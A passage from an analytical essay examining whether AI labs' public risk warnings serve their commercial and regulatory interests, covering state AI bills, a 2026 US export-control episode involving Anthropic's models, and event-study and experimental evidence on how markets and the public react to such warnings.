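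The changes also made the bill easier on Anthropic's competitors, so they are poor evidence that Anthropic planned to burden those companies. They are consistent with Anthropic wanting a law but not too much enforcement. Open-weight developers had more to fear from SB 1047 than Anthropic did, because they could have been sued over what other people did with modified copies of their models.

California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it, and said that it and other leading labs already did much of what the bill required. The endorsement is therefore weak evidence of sincerity. The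 maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small for a company with billions in revenue.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed the legislature in June 2025 went further, forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic did not endorse that version. Its co-founder Jack Clark complained that key definitions were unclear and that large fines for technical mistakes could hurt smaller companies, although the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a softer version in December, modelled on SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it.

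Amodei later wrote that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough" but "felt like all that was possible", and that Claude Mythos Preview had since made the danger undeniable. This explanation for the modest requests is plausible, since Newsom had vetoed the stronger bill. It also implies that Anthropic would ask for more once politicians were ready to listen.

In February 2026 Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, was on the other side, and its donors included Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic's gift was about 0.03 percent of the $65 billion it raised that spring, so a cynical company could easily have afforded it. But the spending is hard to reconcile with any theory that the frontier labs are working together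 to get stricter rules, because Anthropic and OpenAI's president funded opposite sides.

### David Sacks and the start-ups

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied to a post by Clark that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

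Amodei published a reply a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. On SB 53, Amodei clearly has the stronger argument. Sacks has a stronger case about the combined cost of complying with many different state laws, but legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills that year, mostly on subjects Anthropic had not raised. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, so his claims deserve as much skepticism as Amodei's.

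But capture doesn't require bad faith. A sincere company that drafts the rules for its own industry will probably draft rules it finds acceptable. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

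### The government shuts down two models

Anthropic's warnings did not protect it from the export controls the Trump administration imposed in June 2026, which took its two best models off the market for nearly three weeks.

Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, trace the trouble to a contract dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk, the first time an American business had been given that label. Relations improved in April, when Anthropic consulted security agencies about Claude Mythos, then worsened again over which foreign organisations could use it.

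On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos-class technology with safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of the safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about this and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's best models.

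The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Shortly after 5 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

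In late June the government let a small group of American security firms use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government.

### Did the warnings cause the shutdown?

Officials gave a specific security reason for the order. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, quoted one who said another company's claim to have bypassed the safeguards had alarmed the administration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the demonstration had revealed only minor flaws, which other companies' publicly available models could also find, and called the order a misunderstanding.

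If hacking risk alone explained the export controls, the government should have treated similar models alike. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found it unclear why only Anthropic's models faced controls, and noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) observes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, although it had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts in a British government test. But an earlier Mythos model from Anthropic had succeeded more often, so officials could have had a security reason for treating the companies differently.

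Officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct for the export controls. One told Fox Business that the company had not taken their request seriously (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic said officials had given the company no details and it had never refused to fix anything. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a White House official denied that the controls were connected to the Pentagon dispute, while another official complained that "everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor". In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman lists three rival explanations: the Pentagon dispute, the sharing of Mythos with a South Korean telecommunications company, and the failure of the safeguards. He thinks we may never know which was decisive.

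Anthropic's rhetoric probably made the security concern harder to dismiss. According to New Kerala (2026), Sacks argued that the company had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" in need of regulation, so it could not credibly call a flaw in the safeguards minor. Eight months earlier, he had called its warnings fear-mongering. He may only have been pointing out an inconsistency, but he was now using the company's own warnings as a reason to restrict the company. A policy expert told Fox Business that a company that leads the conversation on AI safety and then seems reluctant to act can expect a tough response.

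To know whether the warnings were decisive, we would need to compare Anthropic with a company that warned less but had the same model, flaw and history with the Pentagon. OpenAI comes closest, and it used about an eighth as much risk language as Anthropic in the Financial Times count published that month. But the two companies differed in too many other ways for the comparison to settle much.

The episode still counts against the claim that warnings win favourable treatment from governments. Anthropic, the lab best known for warning about AI, lost its newest product within days of the launch and soon after filing to sell shares. The episode is weaker evidence about motive, because Anthropic may not have foreseen the controls. Its later behaviour is better evidence. If the company warned only because warnings helped it, we would expect it to have become quieter after June, but Amodei made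 his most alarming public appeals that autumn.

### A private draft and a public plan

Anthropic's private requests after June are less flattering to it. In its statement on the controls, it had said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The bill set out such a process.

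Under the draft described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block only models that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. If Anthropic's account of the June flaws is right, this law would have prevented the shutdown.

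Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators and override several state laws on frontier AI. But Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and let the labs pay them. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm to its developer and users, but the draft has no instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. Hashim considers the draft better than FRONTIER on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

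He concludes that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), said the draft represented proposals the company had openly advocated since June. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* did call for independent evaluators and a "surgical" override of state laws. After the leak, the company promised to revise the wording on state laws. Amodei has since said that he had not read the text and that his team went beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

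The draft is poor evidence of an attempt to keep out competitors, because it would have protected every frontier lab from the government. It fits the other version of the claim about favourable rules much better, that a company calls for regulation and then works to weaken it. It also fits a company that had just had its product shut down by officials and wanted a judge involved next time.

Amodei's public plan of November is much more demanding. He proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace development at the frontier. The speed limit would make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, about a sixth to a quarter of the wait it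 wants for all labs. The shorter wait is either a reasonable precaution against losing ground by acting alone or an easy way to look committed.

Who gains from the wait depends partly on whether the law also applies to the leader's rivals. Suppose one lab is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and each must wait three months after reaching the same level. If the leader reaches that level in month 0, it resumes in month 3 and the rival in month 9, so the leader is still six months ahead. This is the frozen lead that Sacks and others complained about in September. If the rival is in a country where the law doesn't apply, it carries on in month 6 and the lead shrinks to three months. If AI is speeding up the leader's research, the leader also gives up the further lead it would have gained without the wait.

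| Rule | The company that proposed or backed it | Smaller rivals | Open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's licensing agency, 2023 | Needs a licence for its best models but can easily afford the process | Pay nothing until they reach the threshold, then need a licence to compete | Could struggle to get a licence for a model they cannot recall |
| SB 1047 as amended, 2024 | Safety plans, audits and possible lawsuits | Pay nothing unless training costs over $100 million | Face legal risk from modified copies |
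| SB 53 and the signed RAISE Act, 2025 | Mostly things Anthropic already did | Little or nothing | Much the same paperwork as other developers |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Pays for evaluators, gains protection from sudden bans | The same, if the law covers them | The same, but a court order after release comes too late |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Evaluators inside the company and a long wait between models | Little until they near the frontier, then the same wait | The same wait, unless they are abroad |

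None of these rules would burden small start-ups most, though Sacks emphasised harm to them. The rules would more plausibly hurt companies about to reach the frontier and American open-weight developers. Parekh reports that Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have disagreed about open-source AI all year. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run such models, so Huang's position also suits his business.

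Amodei's plan would burden Anthropic more than anything it had backed before, which is some evidence of sincerity, but only if Congress might pass it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside the company, and Sacks has called this plan regulatory capture too. But Democrats take control of both houses in January, so supporting a strict law will soon be riskier for a company that doesn't want one. The FRONTIER Act is already under consideration, and Anthropic's lobbyists will have to decide whether to request amendments that resemble the November essay or the October draft.

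## Event studies of how markets respond to warnings

If warnings attract investment, a company's value should rise after a warning that contains no news of better technology. Economists test such claims with event studies, which estimate how much an announcement changed a company's value from how its share price moved around that date. Nobody appears to have published an event study of warnings by the leaders of AI labs. The nearest studies examine model releases and newspaper coverage. Commentators have also linked a few bad days on the stock market to talk of AI danger.

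### From a share price to an abnormal return

Expert witnesses in shareholder lawsuits use event studies to work out how much a piece of news moved a share price. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026) describe the method in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*.

The researcher begins with the event date, the first day on which investors could trade on the news. If a chief executive publishes an essay on a Saturday, that day is Monday. She then chooses an estimation window, a period of ordinary trading before the event, and uses it to measure how the share usually moves with the market. The simplest description of that relationship is the market model:

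share's return = alpha + beta × market's return + noise

Alpha is the share's average return on days when the market doesn't move, and it is usually close to zero. Beta is the share's sensitivity to the market, so a share with a beta of 1.5 tends to rise 1.5 percent when the market rises 1 percent. The abnormal return is what remains after subtracting the return that the model predicts:

abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market's return)

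Suppose a lab's shares have a beta of 1.5 and an alpha of zero. On the day its chief executive publishes a warning, the market falls 1 percent and the lab's shares fall 0.5 percent. Shares with this beta normally fall 1.5 percent on such a day, so the abnormal return is −0.5 − (−1.5), or +1 percent. Although the shares fell, their abnormal return is positive, as the investment claim predicts.

Chance would often produce an abnormal return of 1 percent. Suppose the share's abnormal returns on ordinary days have a standard deviation of 2 percent. The test statistic is then 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. If these returns follow a bell curve, the share has an abnormal return of at least 1 percent, up or down, on about 62 percent of ordinary days. The abnormal return would have to be about 3.9 percent to count as significant by the usual convention.

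News can leak early or take days to affect the price, so researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days to get a cumulative abnormal return. If the lab's abnormal returns were +0.2 percent the day before the warning, +1 percent on the day and −0.4 percent the day after, the cumulative abnormal return would be +0.8 percent. A longer window captures more of the reaction but also adds noise, which makes the reaction harder to detect. The standard deviation grows from 2 percent for one day to about 3.5 percent (2 × √3) for three.

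The choice of benchmark can also distort the result. Johannesson and colleagues give the example of Intel, which announced delays to a new chip technology in July 2020. Intel's shares fell and those of its competitor AMD rose, because investors expected AMD to benefit. AMD's rise would have lifted an industry index that included it, making Intel's abnormal return look worse than it was. The researchers think AI makes this problem more common, because news about one company now affects many others. When Anthropic introduced a tool for legal work in February 2026, shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer all fell.

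A researcher studying warnings can accidentally subtract the effect she is looking for. If a warning frightens investors about the whole AI industry and she compares one lab's share price with an index of AI shares, the price will seem to have hardly moved. Johannesson and colleagues recommend trying several benchmarks, including some that leave out the companies the news affects.

### How many warnings a study would need

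Averaging over many warnings reduces the noise. A researcher can calculate beforehand how many she needs:

number of events = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (noise ÷ effect)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it exists (80 percent power). If warnings raise a lab's share price by 0.5 percent on average and the daily noise is 2 percent, the study needs 7.85 × 16, or about 126 events.

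At the $965 billion valuation investors gave Anthropic in May 2026, an effect of 0.5 percent would still be worth almost $5 billion. A study of fifty warnings could easily miss an effect of this size, but eight would be enough to detect a 2 percent rise in price per warning. A study of a dozen warnings that found no effect would therefore be evidence against a large commercial benefit from warnings, but not against a small one.

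The calculation also assumes that the events are independent. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown on the day he made it, and investors could react to all four statements only on the same Monday, so the statements count as one event. Studying twenty AI companies instead of one doesn't provide twenty times as many independent observations, because their shares tend to rise and fall together.

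### Valuing a lab that has no shares

For most of the period in which labs have issued warnings, OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, but researchers can look at companies that own part of them. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that Amazon has invested in both labs, Alphabet in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI. However, these stakes make up only a small share of each investor's value. Suppose a company worth $3 trillion owns a $150 billion stake in a lab, or 5 percent of its own value. If a warning raised the lab's value by 10 percent, the investor's shares should rise by only 0.5 percent. With daily noise of 2 percent in the share price, researchers would need 126 such warnings to detect that rise. Detecting a smaller effect on the lab would take more warnings than they could realistically collect.

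Taboga also uses futures contracts, traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, that let people bet on what Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares would be worth. After the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the Anthropic contract fell 1.8 percent and the OpenAI contract 5 percent. These prices follow the labs more directly than Amazon's shares do, but Taboga cautions that thin trading and the mix of people who use such exchanges may make the prices less informative.

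Private funding rounds do value the lab itself. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson 2026) lists these rounds alongside the companies' reported sales. The last column here gives the ratio between valuation and sales.

| Anthropic funding round | Valuation | Annual pace of sales | Valuation ÷ sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | Over $5 billion | Under 37 |
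| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | Over $47 billion | Under 21 |

In April 2026, between its last two funding rounds, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly. Its valuation in the next round was two and a half times as high as in February, but its sales pace had more than tripled, so investors paid less for each dollar of sales after the warning than before it. Sales growth can therefore explain the increase that a critic might attribute to the warning. The lower ratio doesn't rule out an effect from the warning, though, because such ratios usually fall as a company grows.

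Funding rounds are also too few for a statistical test, and they have no clear event date. Peterson points out that SoftBank signed an agreement to invest in OpenAI on 27 February 2026, about a month before OpenAI announced the full round. A warning published in mid-March would have seemed to precede a price that a major investor had already accepted.

The event date can be unclear even for listed companies. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but according to Taboga, prices moved mainly between the 24th and the 27th, when Nvidia fell 17 percent. A researcher who looked only at the release day would have missed one of the largest market reactions to AI news so far.

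Other news also often arrives at the same time as a warning. In August 2025, technology shares fell after Altman said that AI might be in a bubble. Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI*, reported that Nvidia lost 3.5 percent and the software company Palantir nearly 10 percent. But investors were also reacting to an MIT study claiming that 95 percent of companies saw no return from generative AI. Altman was warning about share prices, not catastrophe, but even in this case, one of the clearest of a lab leader's words coinciding with a market fall, nobody can say how much he contributed.

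### What happens when labs release models

Model releases are easier to study than warnings because there are more of them and their dates are known. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) first covered releases from 2023 and 2024. Its July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. The paper examines yields on US government bonds, meaning the interest rates investors earn by holding them.

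In theory, bond prices reflect beliefs about AI. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save for the future, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. Either belief should push interest rates up. Fortune (2026) reports a rule of thumb from the economist Basil Halperin that each additional percentage point of growth should add about one point to interest rates after inflation. He argues that a true breakthrough could in theory make Nvidia's shares fall, because higher rates make distant profits worth less today. This makes it harder to infer investors' beliefs about AI from the price of AI shares.

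Andrews and Farboodi found the opposite of what that theory suggests. Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The evidence that this wasn't chance is respectable, but it depends on how many trading days are counted around each release. They replaced the real release dates with random ones from the same years 5,000 times. After they corrected for having tested many bonds, random dates produced a result as extreme about 4 percent of the time when they counted 15 trading days on each side of a release, and 13 percent when they counted 30. A second test, which makes weaker assumptions about how labs time their releases, gave 8 and 15 percent.

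Yields fell mainly around 17 releases when users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI earlier. This suggests that investors were responding to progress in AI rather than to something else that happened in those weeks. It is much less clear what they concluded from that progress. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, but that outcome could be either extinction or unlimited abundance. The same fall in yields could instead mean that investors expected slightly lower growth, or that AI is shifting wealth to people who save more of it.

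*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended the first version of their study to 24 closed and 23 open-weight models. In the 15 trading days after a closed release, yields on 30-year bonds were 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points lower than before. After an open release, they were 0.11 to 0.15 points higher. With all releases pooled, the effect was roughly zero. Open and closed models use similar technology, so investors may care less about how powerful a model is than about who will profit from it. Björkegren also looked at the shares of large technology companies, where the investment claim would apply, but the results were too noisy to support a conclusion.

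In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) provide firmer evidence about shares. They took records of how much people used more than 400 AI models through a service called OpenRouter, and measured how closely each listed company's shares moved with growth in that use. Over the five days around a release by a leading lab, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by 1.7 percent. After adjusting for other known influences on share prices, the difference was 0.9 percent and only marginally significant.

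Labs usually publish safety findings alongside a product release, so a study that counted those findings as warnings could attribute to them a rise of 1 or 2 percent that the product caused. This mistake would favour the hype hypothesis, and it could be several times as large as the 0.5 percent effect in the power calculation.

### Looking for AI risk in market prices

Two researchers have tried to measure AI risk itself. In *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, Campos-Martins (2024) searched the 20 years to March 2024 for days when the shares of 15 American technology companies all moved unusually sharply, up or down. She removed the movements shared with the rest of the market, then looked for news that might explain the remaining dates. She associates these shocks with acquisitions, new products and regulation.

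None of Campos-Martins's twenty largest AI-specific shocks fell in 2023, the year of the moratorium letter and the extinction statement, which is slight evidence that neither document moved the stock market much. But the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 isn't among the twenty either, so her measure could easily miss the effect of an open letter. She estimates that the shocks had almost no effect on Nvidia and none on Salesforce and Tesla, and she calls the zeros surprising. Finding the dates first and explaining them afterwards is also risky, because there is some AI news in almost any week. She says that explanations for the largest shocks were hard to find in the press.

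Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, took 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that mentioned both AI and some kind of risk. Software sorted these into 18 recurring topics, and she matched 14 of them to seven categories of AI risk. She then tested whether shares more sensitive to news about a category earned higher returns. Economists call a risk "priced" if investors demand higher returns for bearing it.

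Misinformation was the only category that was reliably priced. The shares most sensitive to it earned about half a percent a month more than the least sensitive. The category's peaks came mostly from coverage of AI laws, executive orders and companies' voluntary commitments, and Shen thinks it mainly tracks how clear AI policy is. The result may therefore have little to do with false information.

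One of the seven categories, the safety and failures of AI systems, would include warnings about losing control of AI. None of the topics produced a usable series for that category, so Shen could not test whether investors price that risk. Her results are therefore not evidence that investors ignore the labs' warnings or that the warnings make the labs money.

Warnings could plausibly reduce a lab's value by creating uncertainty about regulation. Shen (2025), a different economist of the same name, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* that companies developing AI face more of this uncertainty, and that investors require higher returns to accept it. For the same profits to yield a higher return, the share price has to be lower today.

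### Late February 2026

In early 2026 investors began selling shares in companies that AI might replace. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) includes a small event study of this period, the closest anyone has come to studying how the market responds to one lab's statements. Anthropic had been advertising that Claude could modernise software written in COBOL, an old programming language on which many banks still depend. Gong compared two groups with a benchmark of seven software companies: eight companies that maintain or replace COBOL systems, including IBM and Accenture, and sixteen banks, insurers and other financial companies.

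He centred the main event on 24 February and estimated each share's normal behaviour from about 100 earlier trading days. Over three days, the average cumulative abnormal return was −6.4 percent for the maintenance companies and −2.6 percent for the financial companies.

His robustness check shows that almost all of this came on the first of the three days. When he left out 23 February, the maintenance companies lost only 0.9 percent and the financial companies gained 0.3 percent. The losses that Monday had at least two possible causes. IBM had its steepest daily fall since 2000 after Anthropic said that its AI could modernise COBOL, according to a Reuters report that Gong cites. The day before, the investment research firm Citrini Research had published a widely read essay, written as if from 2028, that looked back on an economic crisis caused by AI taking over office work.

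We can't determine from daily prices whether Citrini's essay, a frightening prediction, or Anthropic's statement, an advertisement, moved the market. Knowing which one did would provide little evidence about the investment claim, because Citrini doesn't sell an AI model and Anthropic had no share price that could have gone up.

On 5 March, Anthropic published something closer to a warning, a report on how AI might affect jobs. Shares in the maintenance companies hardly moved, while the financial companies had an average abnormal return of −3.1 percent over three days. Gong suggests that investors had begun to worry about the difficulty of reorganising such businesses. But he measured the financial companies' returns against those of software companies, so a rise in software shares could produce the same result as a fall in financial shares. Anything that worries investors about one bank also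 usually affects the others, so the sixteen financial companies are not independent pieces of evidence.

### The Monday after Amodei's essay

The September slowdown calls are a better test because they came from the labs and didn't announce a new product. Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, so investors could first react on Monday 14 September. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) gives the closing figures for the American indices. The Asian figures come from 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage.

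| Share or index | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|
| SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI | −10% |
| SK Hynix, which makes memory chips | More than −6% |
| Samsung Electronics | −4% |
| S&P 500 technology companies | −1.67% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.56% |
| S&P 500 | −0.48% |
| S&P 500 communication services, which include Alphabet and Meta | +2.79% |

The reported size of the fall depended on when journalists measured it. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq slid 1 percent, but by the close it had recovered almost half of that. The differences between companies are more informative than the indices. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Nvidia fell more than 3 percent while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose, as investors distinguished companies that depend on endless spending on AI from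 those that could profit by cutting it.

Investors could have drawn several conclusions from the essay, and each would have affected shares differently.

| What investors might have concluded | The labs' own value | Chipmakers | Smaller and open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is more powerful than they had thought | Up | Up | Unclear |
| New rules will protect the leading labs | Up | Down, if the rules slow spending | Down |
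| A slowdown will hurt the whole industry | Down | Down | Down |

The investment claim depends on the first conclusion, that AI was about to become extremely capable. If the essay had mainly persuaded investors of this, they should have expected more demand for chips, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in chipmakers' shares. The other two conclusions predict different effects on OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither company had publicly traded shares to check.

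Alphabet's rise fits the claim that a slowdown would preserve the leading labs' positions, since Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and part of Anthropic. It also fits Roytburg's simpler explanation that Alphabet would save money on data centres. Meta's rise favours the simpler explanation, because Meta trails the leading labs and would gain little from a slowdown that preserved their lead.

Even Nvidia's fall was not very unusual. Assuming a beta of 1.5, the S&P 500's loss predicts a fall of about 0.7 percent, which leaves an abnormal return of roughly −2.3 percent. With daily noise of 2 percent, a move that large happens by chance on about one day in four. SoftBank's 10 percent fall is too large to dismiss as noise, but its shares had a separate reason to fall. Altman had said the same weekend that OpenAI would not go public that year, which meant SoftBank would have to wait longer before it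 could easily sell its stake.

Other news could also have moved prices. Xinhua reports that oil rose to almost $106 a barrel after Saudi Arabia shut a pipeline, and that the previous Friday's inflation figures had been high. Traders saw an 88 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday. The yield on 30-year government bonds reached 5.38 percent. Inflation is a much more ordinary explanation for rising yields than fear of extinction, though in theory that fear could push them up too. The market model removes effects that were proportional to each share's beta, but rising interest rates tend to hurt companies whose profits lie far in the future, as those of many AI companies do.

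Investors had also heard some of this before. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including Amodei, had signed a statement asking the government to help build the tools for slowing AI down (Fortune, 2026). Share prices respond only to the part of an announcement that investors did not expect. If a call for a slowdown would reduce a company's value by 4 percent and investors already thought it 50 percent likely, the shares would fall by only about 2 percent when it came. The September reaction may therefore understate what investors thought the slowdown would cost.

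The market's response on 14 September is modest evidence against the claim that warnings excite investors in general, but it provides very little evidence about whether warnings help the company that issues them. It covers only one day, and the essay called for a slowdown as well as describing a danger. A warning alone might have had a different effect.

### The November sell-off

AI shares fell far more on 5 November, when the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5 percent, about ten times its loss on the September Monday. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance their AI spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Anthropic's prospectus, with its language about existential risk, had been public for ten days by then, so it is unlikely to have triggered the fall.

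The elections do suggest a way warnings could affect prices that event studies would miss. If years of warnings made voters and politicians more hostile to data centres, those warnings would have lost investors money in November, but no single warning would have had a visible effect on the day it appeared. Event studies measure sudden changes in what investors expect and can barely detect slow ones.

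### An event study of warnings

Anthropic's share listing on 19 November 2026 removed the largest obstacle. But if researchers use an estimation window like Gong's, which began about 120 trading days before the event and ended 20 trading days before it, the first warning they could study properly would be from about May 2027.

Researchers should fix the list of warnings in advance and record the minute each one appeared. They should then remove any warning that came within a few days of a model release, financial results or funding news, and any that described a new ability. This would exclude the announcement of Claude Mythos and leave a smaller sample, but one with fewer other explanations for price movements.

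Researchers could still use the warnings they removed for a second comparison, between announcements of new abilities that came with a warning and similar announcements that didn't. If those with a warning raised the share price by 1.5 percent and those without raised it by 1.2 percent, the warning would account for at most 0.3 percentage points of the rise. But comparing two groups takes more data. To detect a difference of 0.5 percentage points with the same noise and power as before, researchers would need about 250 announcements in each group, more than any lab is likely to make in a decade.

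Measuring prices over an hour instead of a day would help much more. A trading day in New York lasts six and a half hours, so if the noise builds up evenly, its standard deviation over one hour is about 0.8 percent (2 ÷ √6.5) rather than 2 percent. The number of warnings needed to detect an average effect of 0.5 percent then falls from 126 to about 20. But an hourly measure would miss slower reactions, such as the one to DeepSeek, and it could not be used for essays that Amodei publishes at weekends.

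Researchers could judge significance with a permutation test that draws random hours from the same quarter. They should also track the shares of chipmakers and rival AI companies. If chipmakers' shares rose along with Anthropic's after warnings, investors would seem to be responding to the power of the technology. The expectation of rules that help Anthropic would be a better explanation if its shares rose while those of its smaller rivals fell.

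The results would also provide evidence about motive. If Anthropic's shares had fallen after each of ten warnings and Amodei then published an eleventh, a wish to please investors would be a poor explanation for the eleventh.

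## Experiments on how people respond to warnings

A randomised experiment can separate people's response to a warning from their response to the abilities announced alongside it, which sales figures and share prices cannot do. The researcher writes the announcement, so she can give one group a description of a model's abilities and another group the same description plus a warning. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in income, politics and interest in technology. If they then behave so differently that chance is unlikely to explain it, the warning is the probable cause.

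These experiments provide evidence about how warnings affect people, but almost none about the motives of those who issue them. They also usually record questionnaire answers given a few minutes after people read something, and those answers may not match what people buy a month later. So far, researchers have mostly used them to test the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms.

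### Extinction headlines and present harms

The claim that talk of AI's existential risks distracts from its immediate harms became prominent in 2023 through an editorial in *Nature*. *Big bang, low bar*, an academic reply, quotes the editorial's call to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim on 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

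Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each treatment group read five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI's threat to humanity's existence, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. They then asked participants whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

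If extinction headlines distract people from present harms, those who read them should rate these harms lower than the control group does. The table shows how much higher or lower their ratings were. A dash means the paper gives no result.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
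| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about three would look significant even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, only the two February increases and the June increase for existential harm were clearly significant.

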